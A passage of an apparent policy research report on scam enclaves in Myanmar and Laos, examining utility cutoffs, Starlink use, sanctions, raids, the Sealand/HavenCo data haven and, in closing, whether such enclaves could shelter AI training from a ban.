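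The militia reacted faster than it had in 2023. It handed 61 people over to Thailand the day after the power cut, and thousands more workers left the compounds over the following weeks. Thailand was also considering arrest warrants for Chit Thu and two of his officers, so the power cut was not the only pressure on him. But building on several compounds along the river resumed within weeks. An AFP analysis of satellite images, carried in PTV News' *Myanmar scam centers booming despite crackdown, using Musk's Starlink*, found construction at Shwe Kokko and dozens of buildings going up or being altered at KK Park between March and September.

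Ordinary residents had a longer and harder time. In November 2025 a rescue worker in Myawaddy told The Star that three out of four people there relied on solar panels (*War-torn Myanmar embraces solar to tackle power crisis*, 2025). Traders replaced Thai fuel with fuel trucked in from elsewhere in Myanmar, at around 4,000 kyats a litre. The Nation reported that by March 2026 filling stations were limiting how much fuel they sold per vehicle, because residents feared that conflict in the Middle East would interrupt supplies again (*Fuel Shortage Fears Spark Long Queues in Myawady Amid Middle East Conflict*, 2026).

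### Starlink as a substitute for cables

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. A customer needs a dish, a clear view of the sky and a subscription, so a neighbour cannot cut the connection at the border. SpaceX can disable individual terminals, however. It has no licence in Myanmar, and users there register their terminals in countries that allow the service and pay from $100 a month.

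Scam compounds had Starlink before Thailand's 2025 cut but used it much more afterwards. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, which found 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in and around Myawaddy in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. AFP photographed nearly 80 dishes on a single roof at KK Park, according to The Citizen's *Myanmar scam cities booming despite crackdown*. Starlink had too little traffic before February 2025 to appear on the regional internet registry's list of Myanmar's providers, but it topped the list every day from 3 July to 1 October.

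On 21 October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. It was unclear when the company had done this, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*. The Star's *Starlink, utilised by Myanmar scam centres, sees usage fall nationwide* (2025) reported that Starlink's share of Myanmar's internet users had reached 14 per cent that summer and fell below 7 per cent by 10 November. The fall began at the end of September, so either SpaceX acted before its announcement or something else had already started to reduce use. The Associated Press found that at least two compounds were still using Starlink after the announcement, in a report carried in PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*.

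SpaceX went much further on 2 July 2026, when it began sweeping restrictions on Starlink and notified account holders by email, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. DVB's *Starlink disruptions hit Myanmar amid crackdown on cyber scam hubs* (2026) reported service providers' estimate that the company had disabled more than a fifth of the active terminals in Myanmar. Many of the people who lost service were civilians and resistance fighters in areas where the military had shut down the ordinary internet. That November, after an air strike killed 11 people in Sagaing Region, Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) linked civilians' lack of warning to the shortage of Starlink connections.

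By August 2026, some scam compounds south of Myawaddy, in territory held by another Karen armed group, had gone back to cables, replacing Starlink with fibre-optic lines from Myawaddy town, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. Their traffic travels over the same networks as ordinary internet traffic. In an Associated Press analysis of more than 200,000 device connections at four compounds, published in CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love*, American-registered companies carried one signal in five.

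### How much electricity was involved

A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, so a one-megawatt supply running all day delivers 24,000 kilowatt-hours. Most of the published figures are small, and they measure different things.

| Supply | Megawatts | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thai contract for Shwe Kokko | 8 | The contracted amount, cut off in June 2023 |
| Contracts for 21 grids in Myanmar, from 2016 | 43.75 | Towns along the border as well as compounds |
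| Thai supply cut in February 2025 | 20.37 | All five border points together |
| Lao supply to Tachileik | 30, then 13 | A whole town, before and after 7 February 2025 |
| Myanmar's grid to Karen State | About 20, then 58 | The whole state, in 2019 and in 2022 |

The 8 megawatts is the only figure for Shwe Kokko alone, and it probably understates the town's later needs, because the town kept growing for at least eighteen months after the contract ended. The generators' capacity is unknown. If each of the five to ten units reported in 2023 was a one-megawatt machine, a common size for container units, they could have replaced most or all of the power supplied under the old contract.

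Diesel on that scale is expensive but manageable. A large generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so generating eight megawatts around the clock would take about 48,000 litres a day, or one or two road tankers. At an assumed $1 a litre, the fuel would cost about $17.5 million a year.

Thai electricity was much cheaper than diesel power. The authority's lost sales work out at about ten cents a kilowatt-hour if customers had used the full 20.37 megawatts all year, and more if they had not. At ten cents, the same supply would cost $7 million a year, so switching to diesel would add about $10.5 million, not counting the cost of the generators. Justice For Myanmar cites a rough United States Institute of Peace estimate that Shwe Kokko's annual profits were $192 million. The extra cost would be about 5 per cent of that.

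Satellite internet was even cheaper. At $100 a month each, subscriptions for the 2,500 terminals that SpaceX disabled would have cost about $3 million a year.

These calculations apply to offices full of computers and phones. Large data centres need many times more power and would need proportionally more tankers.

### Why Boten collapsed and Shwe Kokko did not

Boten's customers had to cross the border from China to gamble, so China could stop them without any help from Laos. Shwe Kokko's scam victims never visit. By 2023 its tenants needed a building, workers, electricity and an internet connection, and if they lost their supplier of either utility, they could pay for another within days or weeks.

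Boten's history supports this explanation. When it lost its Chinese phone lines, it switched to Lao ones, as Shwe Kokko later switched to Mytel and Starlink. But Boten had no substitute for visitors. If its operators had moved most of their business online, as others did later in the decade, the visa checks would have hurt them much less.

The pressure on Boten was also more complete. From spring 2010 China kept adding measures until the halls closed about a year later, and it could arrest operators who entered its territory. Thailand's 2023 measures were partial. It cut one electricity contract but left fuel on sale for another twenty months, and Khaosod English describes its internet cuts since 2023 as inconsistent. Thailand also had more to lose, since it earned money from the electricity and the militia could threaten a busy trade route. China seems to have had little in Boten that it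 wanted to keep.

China used border checks, phone cuts and arrests together, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed. Thailand did not test a long, complete blockade in 2023, when Shwe Kokko still had Thai diesel. The 2025 measures came closer to a full blockade, but by then other suppliers were selling fuel and satellite connections.

Workers may be Shwe Kokko's closest equivalent to Boten's visitors, since many of them reach the compounds through Thailand. Jacob Sims of International Justice Mission told Frontier Myanmar that cutting off Thai utilities was important but not sufficient. He thought Thailand needed to keep blocking them consistently and restrict the movement of trafficked workers across its borders. This would be harder than China's visa checks, because Thailand would have to tell the workers apart from ordinary travellers and watch a river with dozens of unofficial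 crossings.

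## What have sanctions, arrests and demolitions achieved?

Governments have also acted against the enclaves' owners, workers and buildings. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and Thailand sent Shwe Kokko's founder to China. Laos raided the Golden Triangle zone alongside Chinese police, and Myanmar demolished part of Shwe Kokko. The Lao raids seem to have done the most damage to the scam business. As of December 2026, none of these measures had deprived Zhao Wei of his concession or Saw Chit Thu of his territory.

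### Sanctions on Zhao Wei

American sanctions freeze the target's property under American jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with them. Foreign banks often refuse the target's business too, because accepting it could lose them access to the dollar system. In January 2018 the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on Zhao and his network. It accused him of money laundering, bribery, and trafficking in drugs, people and wildlife, according to The Diplomat's *Laos Bestows National Development Award on Sanctioned Chinese ‘Crime Boss’*.

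Laos did not distance itself from Zhao. His affiliates obtained the port and airport projects, and he received the 2022 security medal. On 6 December 2024, nearly seven years after the sanctions, the governor of neighbouring Luang Namtha province gave him another state award, the Third-Class Development Medal, in a ceremony inside the zone. The governor thanked him for giving about 1.3 billion kip ($59,400) to the provincial police.

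The zone also kept growing. Luzzu counted 59 firms there in 2016, and by 2025 the tax register listed 1,849, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of business.

Sanctions of this kind depend on the target needing dollars, American partners or cautious banks. Zhao's company took most of its money in yuan from Chinese customers and investors, and its main partner was the Lao state. The sanctions may still have hurt him. For instance, a foreign airline has to consider the legal risk of paying fees to an affiliate of a sanctioned man, which could make it harder to attract flights to the Bokeo airport. No one can know how fast the zone would have grown without the sanctions.

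### Sanctions on the Karen militia and Yatai

Britain imposed sanctions on Chit Thu and She Zhijiang in December 2023. In May 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, Chit Thu and two of his sons. That September it added She, the Yatai companies, the militia's business manager Saw Min Min Oo, and several militia firms.

The gap between the two American announcements mattered because American sanctions automatically cover any company in which sanctioned people together own at least half. The militia's 20 per cent of Myanmar Yatai was too small to trigger this rule in May. She Zhijiang's stake of about 68 per cent would have triggered it, but the United States did not sanction him until September.

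Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn was among the firms named in September, more than two years after Thailand stopped selling it electricity for Shwe Kokko.

There was probably little for the sanctions to freeze. Myanmar Yatai had very little money in its one reported bank account in the country, and the militia can collect much of its rent and fees in cash, yuan or cryptocurrency. Construction at Shwe Kokko continued through the summer of 2025, after the first American announcement.

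Sanctions may have weakened Chit Thu's position in other ways. They made it more awkward for Thai officials and companies to deal with him, and they gave Myanmar's army another reason to show it was doing something. But their effect is hard to isolate, because Thailand was already considering a warrant for him and China was pressing the army.

### The arrest of She Zhijiang

Thai police arrested She in Bangkok in August 2022 at the request of China, which wanted him for running illegal online gambling. He fought extradition from a Thai jail for more than three years, until an appeal court upheld the order. Thailand sent him to China on 12 November 2025. The outcome of the Chinese case is unclear.

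The business carried on after the arrest of its founder, She. A successor appears to have taken over, and the town kept growing while the founder was in jail. A property company can replace its chairman, the militia that guarded the land didn't depend on him for its soldiers, and the tenants could pay rent to someone else.

### The raids in Laos

Chinese police started the campaign against scams in the Golden Triangle zone. According to the blog Treasures of Laos, officers from China's Ministry of Public Security travelled to Laos in late 2023 and made arrests with the Lao police. The blog gives totals of 462 suspects in December and 268 in early 2024, and says Laos handed over the later group at Bokeo airport. It is a weak source, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline also records that Laos deported 462 Chinese nationals.

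The largest operation came in August 2024. After officials met Zhao, the Lao government ordered every fraud centre in the zone to close by 25 August. Lao and Chinese forces quickly detained 771 people, most or all of them Chinese or Vietnamese, and Laos deported them. Police arrested 60 Lao and Chinese people in later raids.

VietnamPlus' *Laos strictly handles cyber scam crime in Golden Triangle special economic zone* describes an order that the zone's management board issued on its own. The order required every business to have a Lao licence and employers to pay wages in full and on time, and it banned employers from confiscating passports. These rules correspond closely to the abuses that workers had been reporting for years.

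The 771 arrests covered only a small part of the industry, and the public deadline gave everyone else time to leave. In May 2024 the United States Institute of Peace estimated that 85,000 people worked in scams in Laos, most of them probably in the zone. The arrests came to less than 1 per cent of that number. MGR Online (2026), a Thai news site, reports that more than 400 call-centre businesses were operating there in early 2024, so there were about two arrests per business.

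But the number of arrests is a poor measure of what the operation did, because it leaves out scam companies that left to avoid arrest. In February 2025, reporters from The Nation found many restaurants, pubs and hotels closed and several large buildings abandoned in a town that had been busy in 2023, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos Strengthens Control on Call Center Scams as Thailand Targets Fraud Rings* (2025). A staged raid would not close restaurants and pubs, so thousands of customers had probably left.

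Some scammers stayed or came back. MGR Online reported on 13 June 2026 that Lao police had arrested 142 Chinese nationals two days earlier in a village in Tonpheung, the district that contains the zone. Those arrested were working at rows of long tables in a single-storey hall made of metal sheeting. It is unclear from the article whether the village is inside the zone. The hall was more basic than the guarded towers Crisis Group saw in 2023, but it was cheap to build and had everything the business needed.

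Some time before the August order, the People's Supreme Court of Laos also said it aimed to set up a special court in the zone for scam, human trafficking, prostitution and drug cases. It is unclear whether the court ever opened. It would be the first national court known to sit inside any of the casino enclaves, and it would try criminal cases in a zone where the company had arranged private settlements. Judges would still need police who could bring them suspects from the casino district.

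### How far did the zone's tax receipts fall?

The zone's tax office released its results for 2025 in February 2026. Of the 1,849 firms on its register, 551 (about 30 per cent) had stopped operating and the other 1,298 renewed their contracts. Another 165 taxpayers received new tax numbers. Published accounts agree on the counts of firms.

Tax revenue is harder to interpret because the published figures conflict. The Golden Triangle SEZ tax office collected 32,273 million kip in 2025, about $1.5 million. *Golden Triangle SEZ Tax Office Reports Sharp Revenue Decline, Plans Modernization Drive* (2026), from the Lao state news agency KPL, and Vientiane Times' *Golden Triangle revenue slumped in 2025 amid business closures* describe a fall *by* 127,729 million kip, or 48.98 per cent. The Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle SEZ Tax Revenue Plunges 49% in 2025* and MGR Online describe a fall *from*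 127,729 million kip, with the same percentage. Neither version is consistent with the 2025 total.

| Which figure is right | Implied 2024 receipts (million kip) | Fall to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts fell from 127,729 million | 127,729 | 75% |
| Receipts fell by 127,729 million | 160,002 | 80% |
| Receipts fell by 48.98 per cent | About 63,250 | 49% |

The percentage is most likely to be wrong, because it fits neither version of the kip figures. Perhaps the office collected 48.98 per cent of its target for the year, and someone misreported this as a fall of 48.98 per cent.

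The 2024 tax figure of 127,729 million kip may also be unreliable, because it rounds to the 128 billion kip that Vientiane Times (2024) gave as the zone's total revenue for the first eight months of that year. The match could be a coincidence, or someone may have compared eight months of total revenue with twelve months of taxes, in which case the real fall in taxes is unknown. The same article puts total revenue for 2023 at 80.3 billion kip and tax revenue at 30.15 billion, although the tax figure may be only what the border crossing collected. If it covers the whole zone, taxes were slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023.

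The best figure from the published numbers is 75 per cent, but it is provisional. Receipts almost certainly fell, since nearly a third of the firms had gone and every account describes a sharp drop.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall the raids caused. The register doesn't show when the 551 firms closed or what business they were in. Some of the 400 call-centre businesses may have been among them, but many scam companies probably never registered for tax. Officials blamed the fall on the wider economy, poor compliance and a lack of money to survey businesses. Thailand's pressure on the border in early 2025 may also have kept visitors away.

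The sums were small for the Lao government. Even the largest figure for the fall is about $6 million a year, in a zone where Laos puts total investment at around $10 billion. According to The Diplomat, its columnist David Hutt has argued that Laos could act more seriously than Cambodia because most scam profits left the country instead of enriching its national leaders. The tax figures are consistent with this, but they don't include what individual officials earned privately.

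The tax office wants to monitor the income tax on salaries at Zhao's company in the zone, and the fees for foreign employees' residence and identity cards, so that all of this money reaches the state budget, which suggests that some of it had not. The office also needs the company's help to collect from other businesses. Even so, about 75 per cent of firms in the zone file tax returns, compared with 55 per cent across Bokeo province, so on this measure the state's reach is better in the zone.

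### Zhao after the raids

The campaign against scams did not extend to Zhao, the concession holder. Officials announced the August order after meeting him, and gave him the development medal less than four months later. Treasures of Laos claims that he lost some of his power in the zone, but the public record shows him and his company still in place.

In September 2025 the Ministry of Public Security and the zone's executives showed foreign ambassadors around the zone (The Star, *Golden Triangle SEZ in Laos vows safer future, new economy*, 2025). Gao Rong, a vice-chairman of the zone's management council, spoke for the Kings Romans Group. On 18 August 2026 the prime minister, Sonexay Siphandone, visited the zone and met representatives of its management companies. He called for tighter oversight and more sustainable development (The Star, *Lao PM Sonexay calls for stronger regulation of Golden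 Triangle SEZ*, 2026), but the zone's investor would stay.

Business may now be recovering. Srisuk (2026), in *Laos Cracksdown on Golden Triangle Scam Hubs*, describes "clear signs of life and economic revival" that November. This is a local news site's judgement, and a recovery would benefit Laos only if the new tenants are not running the same businesses as the old ones.

### Raids and demolitions at Shwe Kokko

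Myanmar's army began its raids with KK Park in October 2025. On 18 November, six days after Thailand extradited She Zhijiang, the army moved into Shwe Kokko, and Chit Thu's men reluctantly took part. State media reported that nearly 350 foreigners were arrested there on the first day. Karen News' *Buildings suspected of telecom scam use under construction in Hlaingbwe* attributes the Shwe Kokko raids to pressure from the Chinese government.

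The demolitions continued after Myanmar's nominal transition to civilian government. Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the 2021 coup, became president on 10 April 2026, but the military still dominates the political system, according to Eurasia Review's *Myanmar Military’s Arson Campaign Continues Despite Transition To Civilian Government* (2026). Many local news organisations still call his government the junta.

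Officials inspected more than 300 illegal structures in Shwe Kokko and found scams in 77 of them, according to Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko*. They did not publish the names of the people who ran the businesses. A source in the town said the army acted with the militia's agreement and cooperation.

| Date in 2026 | Buildings on the list | Demolished, by official count |
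|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 77 | 3 |
| 11 June | 77 | 56 |
| 6 July | 77 | 69 |
| Mid-October, second phase | 63 | 5 |

Crews took down 53 buildings in the seventeen days to 11 June but only 13 in the next twenty-five. The government had assigned 57 buildings to heavy machinery and 20 to explosives, so demolition probably slowed when crews finished the easier group. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad reported the October figures, citing Myanmar state media, and the 63 buildings appear to be a new list. Crews had finished demolishing one five-storey block the day before that report and were most of the way through another.

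Residents dispute what the demolitions achieved. One told Mizzima, a Burmese news organisation, that crews avoided active sites and demolished empty riverbank buildings that their occupants had stripped and abandoned long before. Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings*, which carries the interview, also reports that scams continued in houses, hotels and guesthouses and that new workers arrived every day. Ordinary people were searched at checkpoints, while vehicles carrying scam workers and equipment passed without inspection.

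These accounts are anonymous and appeared in media that oppose the army, while the official counts come from the army, which wants to look effective. The residents' version is still plausible because Shwe Kokko already had plenty of empty flats. Knocking down an empty block costs its owner money but has little effect on the tenants next door. Satellite images could confirm how many buildings fell, but not whether anyone had been working in them.

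The army went much further at KK Park, where crews had demolished 635 buildings by January 2026, than at Shwe Kokko. This may be because Shwe Kokko is the militia's own town. The army still needed the militia to hold the border, so it had a reason to avoid ruining the town.

### Where the operators went

Some operators left Shwe Kokko for Kyarinn, a village in Hlaingbwe township where Chit Thu was born. Construction of multi-storey buildings began there in late 2025, months before the first recorded demolitions in Shwe Kokko. Chinese buyers paid villagers 1 million to 2 million kyat a plot, less than $1,000 even at the official exchange rate. Chinese nationals directed the construction, and Karen National Army soldiers guard the site and keep outsiders away.

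A local woman told Karen News that many people had moved there from Shwe Kokko after the crackdowns began, and that Chit Thu had arranged places for them to live. Her uncle worked as a night watchman outside the site. Another resident said people thought the buildings could be for scams because they didn't look like hotels. The evidence that the militia is protecting a new site is therefore stronger than the evidence of what happens inside it.

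Another source told Mizzima that the militia no longer directly guarded the scam sites in Shwe Kokko itself but did not arrest the people running them. If so, Chit Thu could tell the army that he had withdrawn his protection while doing little harm to his tenants.

Other operators stayed nearby or moved to different protectors. Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* reports large-scale construction on the edge of Shwe Kokko and a shift of business towards the village of Thit Kathi. South of Myawaddy, another Karen armed group, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, guards sites at Minlatpan, Phalu and Kyaukhtat. Fighting also pushed some operators deeper into Kyaukhtat and into Shan State. A Myawaddy resident thought the business as a whole had shrunk only slightly.

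Prachatai, a Thai news site, noted in June 2026 that prosecutions in the region had widened from scam workers to the financiers and executives accused of running the networks. Financiers are harder to replace than buildings, but She's case shows that removing one developer may not be enough while the same people hold the land.

### Chinese pressure and relocation

A hopeful reading of this record is that host states can act against an enclave when China presses them, and the timing supports it. Laos took no visible action for almost six years after the United States sanctioned Zhao, but mass arrests followed soon after Chinese officers arrived in late 2023. In Myanmar, raids on Shwe Kokko began after China had spent more than two years pressing the army and Thailand. Boten had also emptied under Chinese pressure.

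China can offer and withhold more than the United States can in these places. It is Laos's most important patron, and Myanmar's army needs Chinese support in the civil war. China also sent police who could identify Chinese suspects and take them home. However, scams in the zone were a much bigger problem in 2023 than in 2018, so Laos might eventually have had to act even without Chinese pressure.

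The other reading, best supported by Kyarinn, is that operators move and keep the same protectors. Land there was cheap, construction was quick, and the same militia commander provided the guards. Shwe Kokko did lose buildings, but few compared with the number that officials themselves called illegal.

This second reading fits Laos less well. Zhao remained, but there is no good evidence that he moved scam companies to another site under his protection. The closures, abandoned buildings and lower tax receipts point to a decline inside the zone. The Diplomat predicted that the operators would probably move elsewhere in Laos or the region. If they did, they needed new landlords, unlike Chit Thu's tenants, who could keep theirs.

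The two readings are compatible because China and the host governments wanted different things. China mainly wanted to stop the scams against its citizens and have the suspects returned. Laos and Myanmar's army both wanted to satisfy China, but Laos also wanted to keep its investor, and the army wanted to keep its militia. Arresting tenants met all these aims and left the investor and the militia in place as landlords.

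Laos probably got better results because its police could enter the zone with Chinese officers and expect no armed resistance. Myanmar's army had to negotiate with the people protecting the scams, and it had already failed to remove Chit Thu in 2021.

Neither government has taken the land out of the protector's control. Laos could cancel the concession or replace the company's management, but its prime minister was still discussing the zone's development with the companies in August 2026. Myanmar would have to disarm or replace the militia. Meanwhile, its army was demolishing buildings in Shwe Kokko while Chit Thu's soldiers guarded the construction site at Kyarinn.

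## Has anyone put computers in private territory to escape the law?

The clearest case is HavenCo, which in 2000 began selling server space on an old gun platform in the North Sea whose owner called it a sovereign state. The service was meant to let customers store material that their own governments banned. HavenCo attracted about ten customers, and its hosts on the platform took it over within three years. The casino enclaves later housed far more computers, but operators there used them mainly to run gambling and scams.

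### Sealand

The platform, Roughs Tower, is a deck of 120 by 50 feet on two concrete legs, seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it during the Second World War for anti-aircraft guns. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s, moved his family aboard and declared it the Principality of Sealand.

In 1968 an English court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform lay outside British waters. Sealand's supporters treat this as proof of independence, but according to Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the judge found only that Parliament had not applied the Firearms Act to the platform, and said that Parliament could make laws for British subjects anywhere. In 1978 a German court held that Sealand was not a state, partly because an artificial platform is not a piece of the earth's surface. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial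 waters from three miles to twelve, which put the platform inside them.

Britain has never forced the Bates family out, mainly because the Ministry of Defence did not want to use violence. The family therefore has de facto control without delegated authority, as Saw Chit Thu does at Shwe Kokko, but it has a handful of guards instead of thousands of soldiers.

### What HavenCo promised and what it ran

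HavenCo's founders, the programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met at a conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. They wanted to create a data haven, a place with good computers and permissive laws where people could store information that was illegal at home. Anguilla was unsuitable because it banned pornography and gambling and its courts could close a company, but Sealand's ruler was willing to allow almost anything.

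HavenCo banned spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. It expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records out of reach of a subpoena. Its business plan forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. If Britain took control, HavenCo planned to operate as an ordinary British hosting company.

Lackey (2003), in *HavenCo*, a talk at the hacker conference Defcon after he had left, described how little of this existed.

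| | Promise in 2000 | What HavenCo had |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Machine rooms in one of the legs, filled with nitrogen to keep intruders out | Five racks, mostly empty, and no nitrogen |
| Guards | Four on duty at all times, heavily armed | One or two people on the platform, except when reporters visited |
| Connection | Fast links to several countries, with satellite as a backup | One slow satellite link at first, then a link to the English coast |
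| Secrecy | Machines that even HavenCo's staff could not read | Never installed, for lack of money |
| Business | 19 employees within a year | About ten customers, mostly gambling sites |

Lackey says the Bateses owe him $220,000, so he has a reason to blame them. But he also admits that he kept poor records and let reporters believe that a few switched-off computers were a server room, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

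### Why it failed

No government shut HavenCo down. Its founders spent the first months dealing with reporters and lost track of customer inquiries. Hastings left by the end of the summer of 2000. In 2001 the company covered its running costs only by not paying salaries. Lackey estimated that its hosting cost about ten times as much as comparable space on land.

HavenCo's internet connection was also poor. Until January 2001 it depended on a satellite link of 128 kilobits a second, about the speed of a good home connection at the time. The company that supplied the later link went bankrupt, and HavenCo lost that connection for more than two months. A new satellite link restored some service within a week, but it was so slow that many customers left.

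Payments were a bigger obstacle for the gambling sites that made up most of the market. To take customers' money, a site had to set up a company and a bank account in a recognised country, and it then usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

HavenCo also owed Sealand large sums under their original agreement and could not pay. Nobody pressed for the money at first, since Bates's son Michael was the company's nominal chief executive. In late 2001 an adviser to the family began to complain that HavenCo was damaging Sealand's chances of recognition. The following year the family turned down a film-streaming business because it feared that the United States would press Britain to act against the platform.

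In November 2002 the Bates family took over HavenCo under an agreement to issue shares and repay its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within five days and kept servers he had left on the platform. Michael Bates disputes this account and says he also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo for almost nothing.

Lackey had nowhere useful to take his complaint. A tribunal under Sealand's constitution could only advise the prince, who was the other party to the dispute. A British court might have ruled for him, but only after deciding that Sealand was subject to British law, which would have ended the independence HavenCo was selling.

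The family's version of HavenCo banned copyright infringement and any pornography illegal in the European Union. Its website went offline in 2008.

### Grimmelmann's conclusion

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, not too much. Its founders wanted to defeat other countries' national laws, but they depended on law more than they realised. They needed international law to stop Britain from taking the platform, and Sealand's own law to stop the Bates family from taking the company. Neither gave them much protection, because there were no courts, officials or voters to uphold Sealand's rules.

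Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had argued in an earlier book that governments brought HavenCo down indirectly, through the banks and other companies it needed. Grimmelmann finds this incomplete. The two explanations probably apply to different stages. Trouble with banks helps explain why HavenCo had so few customers, and the weakness of Sealand's law explains how its founders later lost what was left. If HavenCo had earned the millions it forecast, it could have paid the family on schedule, and they would have had less reason to take it over.

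Grimmelmann's explanation of why HavenCo attracted so few customers is at least as important as his legal argument. A company that hides its files on a platform can still have offices and managers at home, and a court there can order it to produce any data it controls. Professional criminals could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card. Most other people could find a recognised country that allowed what they wanted to do, as gambling sites did when they used servers in Europe and publishers of hate speech did when they used servers in the United States. HavenCo's only publicly confirmed customer, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

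HavenCo was never large enough to show whether Britain would have raided it. Sealand's head of security counted on British protection, saying in 2001 that Britain would not let a foreign power seize the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only man aboard.

Grimmelmann thinks that a data haven able to resist other states would need police, courts and public support, and so would look much like a state. His example is Iceland, which in 2010 set out to give journalists unusually strong legal protection. The casino enclaves fall between Sealand and a state. They have far more guards, residents and money than Sealand had, but they are no better at protecting a tenant from the landlord.

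### Computers in the casino enclaves

The best evidence of the equipment at Shwe Kokko comes from raids in November 2025, when the army and Chit Thu's militia seized more than 20,000 mobile phones and over 3,000 computers, according to The Nation's *Myanmar raids Shwe Kokko scam hub* (2025). That is almost seven phones for each computer, which suits a business whose staff run many false identities at once.

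These totals don't include the types of computer. If they were ordinary office machines, each might perform about 10¹² FLOP a second, so all 3,000 together would match only three AI chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The computers and phones would have needed roughly half a megawatt, a small part of the 8 megawatts Thailand once supplied to the town. The seizures probably missed a lot of equipment, since the town was large and operators had been moving out. But even a hundred times as many office computers would match only 300 such chips.

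The army's seizures at KK Park a month earlier included 30 sets of Starlink equipment, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta says it seized 30 Starlink receivers in scam center raid* (2025). With a good connection, the compounds could do most of their work on cheap machines.

According to Cheng, Shwe Kokko's developer, Yatai, had advertised a more ambitious plan to build a "smart city" for the IT industry, where a blockchain would record every transaction. A blockchain is a shared ledger with copies on many computers, which makes past entries hard to alter. A Singapore company, BCB Innovation, developed the ledger and a payment app called Fincy.

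Fincy went online in 2020 without approval from Myanmar's government, and people used it to gamble and to move money into Shwe Kokko. After this became public that August, BCB announced it was withdrawing Fincy from the project. As with HavenCo, an outside company that handled the money had to consider its reputation and its home government.

A payment ledger for one town needs very little computing, and the servers can be anywhere. The blockchain seems to have been useful to Yatai mostly as advertising and as a way to avoid the banks.

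Scam operators used the enclaves' walls and guards to keep workers in and police out, whereas HavenCo had wanted to protect the computers. The operators' computers were cheap and easy to replace, so they could lose thousands of them and start again in a new building.

The reported plan for data centres at Satuyé in Honduras remains unconfirmed. It is unclear whether anyone will build data centres in the Golden Triangle zone.

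### Data embassies and ordinary zones

States can also agree to set up a data embassy, a set of servers that a government keeps in another country under its own law. Estonia, which holds some of its most important public records only in digital form, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server space without Estonia's permission. The copies are a precaution against an invasion or a cyberattack at home.

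Estonia keeps servers in Luxembourg with much of the protection HavenCo wanted, including premises that the local police cannot simply enter. Luxembourg granted this protection by treaty and took little risk in doing so, because it knew who the tenant was and what the servers were for.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend the idea to AI. It would let other governments have their own data centres in the kingdom, and let private companies run some under a foreign state's law if that state agreed. This is closer to a legal shelter for AI training than anything in the casino towns. But a developer would escape Saudi law only by coming under another government's law, so a developer trying to avoid an AI ban would need a foreign state willing to ignore it.

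Large data centres also operate inside ordinary special economic zones. In January 2025 Malaysia and Singapore signed an agreement for a joint zone in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor was already a major location for data centres, including some built for AI chips. Companies come for land, electricity, tax breaks and the short distance to Singapore.

Malaysia still governs the Johor zone. Its police and courts have their normal powers there, and the national power company supplies the electricity. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American-made AI chips or ship them through the country. Johor shows that a special economic zone can attract the equipment needed for AI training, but this zone has the backing of a reliable state. An investor spending billions of dollars would have good reason to prefer that backing to promises from a militia.

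### What would be different for AI training

HavenCo's shortage of customers is the least reliable guide to what would happen under an AI ban. Some ordinary country usually allowed what people wanted to do, so they didn't need Sealand. If nearly every country with good data centres joined a ban, a developer determined to break it would have few lawful alternatives and might pay much more for a haven than a gambling site would. If several capable countries stayed out, the developer could go to one of them, as HavenCo's potential customers did.

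HavenCo's slow connection would also matter less to a developer training a model. A website has to answer its visitors all day, but a developer can bring in training data on hard drives and carry out the finished model the same way. Even at the 8 megabits a second of HavenCo's faster link, a one-terabyte model would take less than twelve days to send. Over the original satellite link, it would take about two years.

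Other weaknesses would be worse for an AI developer. HavenCo needed a few racks of ordinary servers, and scam operators need office computers that any shop sells. AI training needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so a developer could not spread them across rented houses and flats, as scam operators have done with their staff.

The equipment would also tempt the landlord. At an assumed $30,000 each, ten thousand chips would cost $300 million, more than the rough estimate of $192 million for Shwe Kokko's annual profits. If Chit Thu seized them, the developer would have no court to turn to, and complaining abroad would reveal what it had been doing. The developer could try to make keeping it as a tenant worth more to him than taking the chips, for instance by paying rent in instalments or employing the only engineers who could run them. HavenCo had a similar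 advantage while Lackey was the only technical employee on the platform, but lost it when he handed over the passwords.

A developer would face the same personal exposure as HavenCo's imagined corporate customer, because its owners, engineers and bank accounts would probably be in countries that had accepted the ban. Scam bosses have often taken that risk, but She Zhijiang's arrest in Bangkok shows that even they can misjudge which countries are safe. A developer that wanted to sell its model openly would have to deal with banks and customers in countries that had accepted the ban, as the gambling sites did. A developer that wanted the model only for its own use, or a government acting through a private company, would be much less exposed.

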